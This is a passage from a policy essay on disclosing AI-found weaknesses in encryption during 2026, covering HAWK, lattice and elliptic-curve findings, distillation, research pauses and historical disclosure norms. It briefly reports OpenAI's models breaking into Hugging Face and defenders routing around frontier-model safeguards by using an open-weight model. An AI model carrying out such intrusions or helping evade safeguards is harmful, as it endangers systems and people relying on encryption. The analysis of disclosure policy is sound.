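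Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion, which is slightly better evidence of good faith because the company could have refused the study. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September for slowing the industry down, and the finding supported his case. Investors also may not mind hearing that a company about to go public is making faster progress. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by labeling each redaction as dangerous information, a trade secret or both, and letting METR confirm the labels. This would take little work, and the GPT-4 report did not do it for the details it withheld.

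### What rivals can learn from a model's answers

Keeping weights secret does not stop competitors from learning from a model they can use. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Stanford team that cheaply adapted Meta's LLaMA in 2023 did this with 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The developer doesn't get the original weights or training methods, but its model can reproduce much of the original's behaviour at a small fraction of the cost. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

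OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, but distillation does not explain everything that Chinese models can do. Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's hacking skill to practice in controlled environments, which doesn't require outputs from another company's model.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, is a much greater threat to a model on general sale than to Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use. Safeguards on the public version, Fable 5, help less than they seem to, because a rival that could not easily collect the model's answers about hacking could still collect its answers about programming, and much of the skill needed for hacking is programming skill.

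A company worried that rivals will train on its models' outputs has another reason to keep its strongest models private and publish only selected results. Mills gives the example of an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. A rival can't train a model on one proof, but learning that a model can find one may be enough to make it spend more on trying to build its own.

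## Encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe nobody can solve quickly, so a model that can prove famous theorems may also be able to weaken it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used their strongest models to show that some of these problems were easier than experts had thought, and the companies then had to decide whom to tell.

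### Why a mathematical weakness is hard to repair

A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is harder to fix than a bug in a web browser, which one company can patch for every user. Thousands of products use the same algorithm, and their programmers may all have followed the standard correctly. The only lasting repair is to switch to an algorithm based on a different mathematical problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, has to approve the replacement. Manufacturers then have to build it into their products, and both ends of a connection have to support it before either can drop the old one. This last step can take many years. In 2015, many servers still accepted the export-grade keys of the 1990s.

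The NSA (2026) pointed out on 2 December that some equipment may never get the replacement. Devices check digital signatures to confirm that a software update is genuine. Manufacturers often build that check into the hardware, so if somebody learns to forge the signatures, the owner may have to buy a new device.

Work to replace RSA and similar systems had begun before AI found any weaknesses. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break them. Nobody has built one that large, but in 2024 NIST began publishing standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines. The official timetable was slow. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important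 systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures and until 2035 to finish everything else. In March, Google had recommended a deadline of 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

Meanwhile, a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and read it once it has an attack. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting it. Suppose an organisation needs *y* years to replace its encryption, and its data must stay secret for *x* years. Any attack that arrives within *x* + *y* years will expose something that still matters. A hospital that finishes in 2035 and has to protect its records for 20 years is therefore at risk from any attack that appears before 2055. Finishing in 2027 would bring that date forward to 2047. (Signatures are different, because forging one achieves little after everybody has stopped trusting the algorithm.)

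Coordinated disclosure works less well for ciphers than for software bugs. The finder of a software bug can publish safely once users have installed the fix, and 90 days is often enough time for that. Publishing an attack on a cipher could still do harm years after the last user has switched, because anyone who had saved messages encrypted with the old cipher could then decrypt them.

### HAWK and the lattice papers

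Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed three sets of findings in 2026, and revealed least about the one that mattered most to ordinary users.

| | HAWK | Lattice standards | Cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| In use at the time? | No | Yes, increasingly | Yes, widely |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers and NIST | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
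| What the public got | The full attack, on 28 July | The full papers, on 30 November | Confirmation that weaknesses exist, on 2 and 5 December |

HAWK was a candidate for an American post-quantum signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it offered only to vetted organisations, had worked with one researcher to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. If a scheme should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its key strength reduces that to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

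This case was easy because nobody relied on HAWK. The attack exposed no one's messages, and NIST could choose something else. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Such a result can be interesting without being useful to criminals.

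The lattice papers concerned standards that companies had already begun to adopt. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Generating the grid from a list of directions is easy, but if the directions are awkward enough, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is extremely hard. NIST's standards for agreeing on keys (ML-KEM) and for signatures (ML-DSA) rely on this kind of problem. They use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern keeps the keys small. The worry was that the pattern might also help an attacker. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled asking people in 2022 why they would "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would avoid the risk, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him.

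Anthropic's model found that the pattern helps an attacker, at least in theory. The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, growing roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of each component of the lattice. If breaking a system takes 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2^256 to 2^512. If it takes *n*^(log *n*) steps, with logarithms to base 2, the same doubling raises the work only from 2^64 to 2^81.

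Those figures leave out the constants, which are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the first statement from a new group of independent cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are already impractical. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the slower growth does not directly make keys weaker. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the group, said that running the attack would take something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe" (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*).

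Anthropic had shared these results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. Aaronson did not see why it waited once rumours were circulating, since the papers posed no imminent threat. The delay was useful because it gave readers an expert assessment on the same day as the papers. Without it, they would have had to make sense of "quasi-polynomial" from headlines. But the experts could have continued checking in public, and by the last week of November Anthropic's silence was doing more harm than the results could have done.

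Secrecy also failed when the main paper's title leaked. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. The Partnership on AI had once suggested that researchers use hashes to keep credit for delayed work. But a hash protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess, and someone used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched.

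### The rumours of late November

People had speculated since October that AI companies were hiding an attack on RSA, according to *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft fact-checking page from America 2.0. The rumour began to spread quickly on 25 November, when Aaronson wrote that the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". He predicted that some of the undisclosed algorithms would break systems in use. The next day, a headline in *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Aaronson's post in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), thought much of the early panic came from misreading it.

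On 27 November Aaronson tried to reassure people. He said that the one breakthrough he had specific information about, evidently the lattice attack, would not endanger any system in use, and that he had heard only rumours of anything worse. By then people were also claiming that AI had settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A positive answer could undermine most encryption. America 2.0 rated the evidence for an RSA break as low on 28 November, because nobody had published a method or broken a key of realistic size. The 896-bit number that Claude had helped to factor in September was far smaller than the 2,048-bit keys that websites normally use.

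Some critics called Aaronson a rumour-monger, and one demanded that his university fire him. He answered that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him direct questions. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Ben Recht (2026) complained more generally about "irresponsible rumor mongering" and pointed out that 32 years after Shor's discovery there was still no useful quantum computer. His point about quantum computers was a good answer to people frightened by the lattice papers, but it didn't address the possibility that an ordinary computer could exploit some other weakness, and the following day the NSA announced that companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

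Aaronson's first post was vague enough to mislead people, but he was right that the companies were holding back something that affected deployed systems. The people who could have corrected the wilder claims were not free to speak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian said he understood that experts who had been told of the findings were sworn to secrecy, and would risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they talked. The members of the American biosecurity board had the same problem over bird flu, when confidentiality kept them from correcting leaks.

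### What the public has learned

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries combined with quantum computing posed a significant threat. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly backed the faster move. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the mathematical cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti said he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA.

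The two official messages are compatible because a weakness can be serious for a military secret that must be kept for 30 years but irrelevant to this week's online banking. The agencies did not explain this, and few readers could have worked it out from the announcements. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly. Bitcoin, which relies on public-key signatures, fell sharply, while shares in security companies rose. Anyone told in advance could have profited from these price changes, a temptation that the referees of the bird flu papers did not face.

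NIST posted a short statement late on 3 December. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, and promised an earlier date for retiring the older standards. Soghoian noticed that the statement named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming the main facts. The companies said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their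 methods or the exact dates of discovery. They would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

The White House promoted the statement, and an official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026), "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings cracked them or only weakened the assumptions behind them.

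Outsiders had already been working out the first of those points. The NSA's guidance of 2 December told operators to find and remove several methods that were not on its approved list for national security systems, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not call them broken. It also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, compared the methods the NSA had flagged with those it had tolerated. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be little threat without a machine to run it. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was broken.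 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*).

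Elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography, protects much web browsing, messaging and banking. A user adds an agreed point on a curve to itself *k* times by a special rule, keeps *k* as the private key, and publishes the resulting point. Computing that point is quick, but recovering *k* from it on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps with the best published attack. Cryptographers call a system broken if somebody finds a substantially faster method, even one that is still too slow to use. If the new attack took 2^100 steps, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to recover one key. If it took 2^80, the same machine would need two weeks. The number of steps matters more than almost anything the companies have disclosed, but nobody outside the briefed circle can tell which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth.

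Valsorda's reasoning also shows a problem with partial secrecy. The NSA could hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at what was weak. Its official advice gave outsiders a clue, much as a gap in published physics research led Georgy Flerov to guess in 1942 that the Americans had an atomic bomb project.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) was formed at the height of the rumours. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Green. Most work at universities in the United States, others are based in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore, and a few have posts in industry. They serve in a personal capacity.

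CIRG offers advice on disclosing a break, communicating with the people it affects and planning for the next one. It has no formal power to make a company share a result, stop it from publishing or order anyone to change a cipher. Its influence depends on its members' reputations and on companies' willingness to share their findings. Anthropic shared the lattice results with several future members, but the group's first statement does not cover the undisclosed weaknesses.

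Some CIRG members have a personal stake in what they review. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, co-led the team behind two of the algorithms that NIST adopted. That could make him slow to accept that they are weak, but it also makes him one of the few people who can quickly judge an attack on them. The group includes specialists in both designing and breaking ciphers. Because Anthropic published the lattice papers in full, anyone can check the group's assessment of them, but outsiders could not check its assessment of a secret attack.

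The members advised people to continue moving to the post-quantum standards, choose the strongest version practical for them, and combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them to read a message. This is sensible advice in a year when researchers found weaknesses in both the old cryptography and the new. The members also asked NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if those are less efficient.

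Their most original request was that AI companies also report their failures, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10% chance that a cipher has a serious flaw. If a company's model would find such a flaw 80% of the time but finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2%. If the company made a brief attempt that had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance falls to about 9%. Cryptographers therefore need to know the effort to interpret a failed search. Anthropic had provided some of this information by reporting that it found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones.

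Publishing a full list of the systems that resisted attack could reveal a weakness still under embargo. If a company's list left out 256-bit elliptic curves, readers would infer that it had found a weakness in them. Companies could report their failed attacks to CIRG privately, or agree in advance to publish them at fixed intervals after a delay, so that an omission would reveal less.

### Whether to slow the research

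Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on 4 December against slowing legitimate research. Anthropic and OpenAI summarise her view as being that slowing such research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies added that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attacks, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

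The strength of this argument depends on how quickly others will find the same weaknesses. The companies wrote that they had found them separately, but the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had replicated Anthropic's discovery. Separate discoveries within a month or two would suggest that a third company could follow soon. But if OpenAI's researchers already knew that an elliptic-curve attack existed, they had a valuable hint, and their success is weaker evidence of how soon somebody without that hint would succeed, though everyone has had it since 7 December.

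The day after the joint statement, Axios reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. According to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. The administration requested the pause, just as the NSA had requested reviews of cryptography papers in the 1980s, but this time the companies had gone to the NSA themselves.

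A pause makes sense if American companies are so far ahead that theft is the quickest way for anyone else to get an attack. If foreign researchers are close behind, a pause mainly keeps defenders from learning about other weaknesses. The companies seem to lean towards the second view, since they have just written that "American labs are not the only research labs". A short pause to improve security could be worthwhile either way, but a long one would be much harder to defend because the models will keep improving at mathematics even if nobody uses them to study ciphers.

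Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards will probably hinder some criminals, but CIRG's members used AI models to optimise the lattice attack and estimate its cost. If the safeguards cannot distinguish reviewers from attackers, independent checking will become harder as the need for it grows. The companies could exempt vetted cryptographers, as they do with security researchers.

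### Demands for details or proof

Soghoian's main fear was that, without solid information, organisations would rush through something like the Y2K upgrade of the late 1990s without its years of planning and testing, and break important systems. An administrator who knew that only 256-bit curves were affected, for example, might switch to a larger curve or to RSA as a stopgap, then replace everything else carefully. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, which he saw as setting a strategic priority rather than declaring an emergency. He may be right, but people without access to the findings cannot check.

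There is little reason to publish the attack itself while most of the internet still depends on elliptic curves. The case for naming the affected algorithms is stronger. Keeping the names secret made attackers search longer, but most of that benefit was gone after the *New York Times* report. Official confirmation would then mainly help administrators who were still guessing which algorithms were affected.

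A company could also prove that it had an attack without revealing how it worked. Outsiders would create a public key in a way that left nobody knowing the private key, and the company would reply with the private key. This test works only if the attack is fast enough to carry out. For a slower attack, the company might use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why. Shamir's identification scheme, which the Army ordered kept secret in 1987, used the same idea. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff describes how Google kept a quantum computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, and judges that this backfired.

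Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer any such proof in their joint statement. A proof would have ended suspicions of exaggeration, and perhaps some rumours about RSA, but every attacker with a store of recorded traffic would also have learned exactly which system to work on. For now, it might be better to let a few cryptographers with no ties to the companies or the NSA examine the attack and report only which algorithms it affects and how urgent the danger is. CIRG could choose these cryptographers, although they would have to accept the secrecy that made the briefed experts so unhelpful to the public in November.

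### The NSA's two jobs

When the companies reported their findings to the US government, they also gave them to the NSA, the country's main codebreaking agency. The NSA protects American systems but also reads foreign traffic, so it could use a weakness against others until they replaced their encryption. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, yet it had given the public more useful technical information than any other agency. He also asks whether it already knew about the weakness, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If it had found the weakness years ago and kept it secret to exploit, disclosing it then could have allowed a slower and cheaper migration to new encryption. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks this process is biased towards secrecy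 and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

In December the NSA publicly urged people to abandon the weak systems and, according to the Axios report, did so sooner than even the companies had expected. This is some evidence against the worst suspicion, because an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the flaw would have had good reason to keep quiet. But the warning does not show what the agency knew in earlier years, and if it has an attack, it can still read any foreign traffic it has already recorded.

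Other countries depend on the same curves and had no part in the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, confirmed that it was new and valid. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, but a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia had to rely on press releases, Valsorda's deductions and the *New York Times*. No foreign government appears to have complained publicly. But Indonesia stopped sharing flu samples in 2007 because it thought others were getting the benefits, and governments that learn late about a flaw in their own encryption may similarly decide they need their own ciphers, or their own AI models to look for other flaws.

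## What made some settlements last

The dispute over the encryption weaknesses is too recent to have a settled outcome. The other eight produced arrangements that lasted from a week to a quarter of a century. In several rows of the table, a government or a company decided alone, without any real agreement.

| Case | Who held the knowledge | Who could fix the problem | How soon others would find it | Who could enforce a rule | Rule | How long it held |
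|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review of cryptography papers | A few dozen academics, and secretly the NSA | Nobody could restore lost intelligence | A few years separated the secret and public discoveries of RSA | The NSA, only over people who needed its licences or money | Voluntary review before publication | About a decade from 1981 |
| Encryption exports | Programmers in many countries | Nobody could restore lost intelligence | Strong ciphers were already available abroad | The US government | Licences for strong encryption | Loosened from 1996, mostly gone in 2000 |
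| Software flaws | Anyone who looked | The vendor, often within weeks | 6% to 20% a year in 2017 estimates, faster with AI | Finders, by publishing | Private report, then publication | Since about 2000; deadlines now shrinking |
| Bird flu papers | Two laboratories and their reviewers | Vaccine makers and health agencies, over years | Unknown | The Dutch government; journals by choice | Redaction and a moratorium | Three months; one year |
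| Gain-of-function funding | Virologists | Laboratories could reduce accidents but not rule them out | Unknown | The US government, over its grantees | Pauses and special reviews | Three years, then seven; 2026 ban not fully in force |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Nobody; detectors helped a little | Six months | Nobody | Staged release | Nine months |
| Model weights | Developers in several countries | Nobody can recall a copy | Four to seven months for hacking skills in 2026 | Governments, which have mostly not tried | No common rule | Meta's researchers-only access lasted a week |
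| Withheld models and evidence | Single companies and their chosen partners | The company, or makers of the software at risk | Months | The company itself | Restricted access; redacted reports | Two months for Mythos Preview's general abilities |
| Encryption weaknesses | Two companies, governments and briefed experts | Standards bodies and manufacturers, over years | Perhaps a month or two | The companies; the US government by request | Secret methods and a research pause | The type of cipher leaked within days |

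Only coordinated disclosure of software flaws counts as settled in the strong sense, meaning that most people follow the rule, breaking it has consequences, and it has survived a hard case. It held during Spectre and Meltdown, when vendors needed more than twice the usual time to prepare fixes. The NSA's review of cryptography papers lasted about a decade, but the agency could do nothing when John Gilmore posted Merkle's paper.

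### What decides whether publication helps attackers

AI researchers have often borrowed from software security, the one field with a settled rule. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe warned them not to assume that software security's lessons would apply to AI, as both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had done. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate the model, argued that a delay of several months was too long because software flaws often stay private for only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in information security.

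Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a list of factors for judging whether publishing a given kind of knowledge would do more to help deliberate misuse or protection against it. They considered only those two effects, so a result that does badly on their test might still be worth publishing for its medical or economic benefits.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with *counterfactual possession*, the idea that somebody would get the knowledge even without publication. Publishing a result does little extra harm if attackers can discover it themselves or learn it from one another, and little extra good if defenders already know about it. But Shevlane and Dafoe do not let researchers excuse a paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

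Asking what would happen if every group followed the same rule is a good way to choose a norm, since otherwise each group can justify publishing by saying that others do. But it doesn't reliably predict the effect of one release when the rest of the field has not accepted the norm. If an American company withholds a model's weights while Chinese companies publish similar ones, withholding them may prevent very little harm.

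The next factor is whether people can *absorb and apply* what they read. A paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or it may be useless without money and practical skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) makes the same point about AI and biological weapons. Publication therefore most helps people who can use a result but not discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

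Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers. Fifty could discover a technique themselves, and 700 could not use it even after reading the paper. Publication gives it to the other 250. Now suppose AI tools make both discovery and use easier, so that 200 could discover it and only 300 could not use it. Publication now gives it to 500. If the tools improve until 900 could discover it, publication can help at most 100 more. Better AI can therefore make publication more dangerous for a while and then almost irrelevant, even though the number of capable attackers rises throughout.

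Different parts of a publication help different people. A new insight is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would *work on a defence* because of the publication, and whether an *effective defence* is possible. A superficial flaw is easier to remove than one basic to how a system works. Some attacks are too powerful for any defence, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker.

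A defence also has to reach the people who need it. A company can fix its website for everyone at once, but door locks can't be updated that way. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the usual practice in computer security.

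Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble the locks, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody wants to give up. Automatic detection would not solve the problem. The developers of Grover, the fake-news model, found that after a detector had filtered the model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in computer security.

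### How the warning has held up

The evidence from GPT-2 for this warning is mixed. OpenAI's detector was too inaccurate to rely on, but OpenAI found little misuse during the staged release. Open weights fit the warning better, since a developer cannot patch copies that other people have downloaded.

Hacking is one of the most urgent misuses of AI in 2026, and the practices of computer security apply directly to it because the weakness is usually in software and a vendor can often fix it. Those practices also worked for the researchers who used AI to disguise toxins from DNA-screening software, even though biology was supposed to be a poor match, because a small number of companies could install the patch before publication.

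Computer security has become less like the field Shevlane and Dafoe described, in which patches took weeks to write and then spread easily. Maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws that AI finds, and elliptic-curve encryption is more like Blaze's locks because it may take years to replace. The list of factors has therefore been more useful than the general contrast between AI and computer security.

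Restriction can hurt defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models but ran into the models' safeguards. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), they instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

### The case for transparency

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that AI developers should learn from the security community's experience. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but they object that designers come to rely on secrecy and that fewer outsiders can find the mistakes.

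The security community took decades to build disclosure norms, and Hall and colleagues see AI companies repeating the early stages of that process. Their terms of service discourage outsiders from looking for flaws, and some developers have told researchers to redact their findings.

Their most useful example is the anonymisation of personal data. Around 2000, organisations believed they could safely publish large datasets after removing people's names. Researchers then identified individuals in data released by AOL and Netflix. No patch could make those datasets private again, but the demonstrations made organisations more careful about publishing new ones and encouraged better mathematical definitions of privacy. Publishing an attack can therefore help even when nobody can repair the damage, if people can avoid repeating the mistake. A ministry that has not yet bought a vulnerable system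 benefits from a warning in the same way.

Hall and colleagues caution against copying the security field's procedures unchanged. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private or copyrighted, so more people have a stake in what a developer discloses. Publishing the measures used to train or test a model can also make them easier to game.

They say much less about misuse, and briefly compare it with the misuse of encrypted messaging. Kerckhoffs's principle is least helpful here. It lets a designer publish almost everything because one small secret, the key, protects the system, and users can replace a key that leaks. A developer whose model weights leak has no such remedy. The argument for transparency is therefore strong for safety tests and descriptions of how a model behaves, but much weaker for the model itself.

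### Six explanations for durability

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes, especially when the same governments and companies appear in several of them. But the exceptions among these cases rule out some simple explanations.

*A party able to fix the flaw* gives an embargo a natural end. The virologists had nobody who could install a patch, so any date for releasing the missing details would have looked arbitrary. But a settlement can last without such a party, as the NSA's review did for a decade. Having one also may not be enough, because people will wait only for a fairly quick fix, and makers of encryption products need many years to fix elliptic-curve systems.

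*A fixed time limit* has worked very well for Project Zero and badly almost everywhere else. The flu researchers' 60-day moratorium lasted a year. The 2025 order on gain-of-function research called for a new policy within 120 days, and the policy came almost a year late. The NSA's two-year trial went on for about a decade. Project Zero's limit works because it can publish without anyone's help when the time runs out. Ending a halt to research usually requires officials to agree on new rules, and the people waiting cannot make them hurry.

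Many of the arrangements that lasted *reward compliance*. People who find software flaws get credit and sometimes a bounty, and the physicists of 1940 could expect journals to print their original submission dates. NeurIPS authors gained nothing from describing the dangers of their work, and many wrote perfunctory statements. But rewards do not necessarily end opposition. Software companies accepted 40-bit keys in return for quick export approval and kept lobbying against the controls.

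*A clear definition* makes a rule easier to follow but does not protect it. The 40-bit limit was unambiguous, yet it gave way within a few years. P3CO's vague definition of a dangerous pathogen experiment lasted more than seven, mainly because so few projects went to review. The clearer American policy of 2024 never took effect. Clear definitions also go out of date. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) noted that some of the more worrying research may fall outside the current official categories. Even before the latest change of policy, RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) reported that institutions lacked clear guidance on handling such results.

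*A trusted decider* matters when a rule leaves a lot to judgment. American physicists trusted Breit's committee in 1940, partly because they shared its fear of Germany. Critics of gain-of-function research did not trust NIH to review experiments it wanted to fund. Vendors have often disliked Project Zero's decisions, but they knew the disclosure date in advance, so they did not need to trust its judgment about each flaw.

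A secret is easier to keep when few people hold it, but redaction of the bird flu papers failed even though they came from only two laboratories. In 1939, one Paris group's refusal was enough to end the physicists' pact. The rule for disclosing software flaws has lasted longest, even though thousands of people look for them. It only delays publication, so it can survive some defections that would end a permanent secret.

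Across the cases, the best predictor of whether a settlement lasts is what people lose by abandoning it. A vendor that ignores a report may see the flaw published, and a finder who publishes at once may lose a bounty and the goodwill of other researchers. Each side can hurt the other, and each benefits from waiting. Gilmore had nothing to lose, and neither did the Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy is an exception because he kept his copy of GPT-2 private after hearing a good argument, but the copy was so weak that he gave up little by withholding it.

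### Four kinds of frontier AI knowledge

Vulnerability disclosure is the obvious precedent for handling flaws that models find, and it works as long as somebody can fix them in time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that AI agents are weakening this system, because many people can now find the same flaw cheaply and independently. It proposes giving defenders a new model before the public gets it, so that they have a better model than attackers do. A general release equips both sides equally, and withholding the model from everyone leaves both with the previous generation.

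OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6, though at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a limited preview for trusted partners on 26 June. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, the date of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Thirteen days is enough to find many flaws but not to fix most of them. But the window cannot be very long, because other developers are close behind. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek has said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading ones.

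Early access also leaves out defenders whom nobody thought to invite. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites this as a reason for publishing its own software for AI-driven attacks without vetting users. It argues that poorly funded defenders would find it hardest to pass vetting, while well-resourced attackers hardly need the software. But it concedes that lack of expertise is a real barrier for the typical attacker. Such attackers are in the Goldilocks zone, and Shevlane and Dafoe warned against considering only the most capable adversaries.

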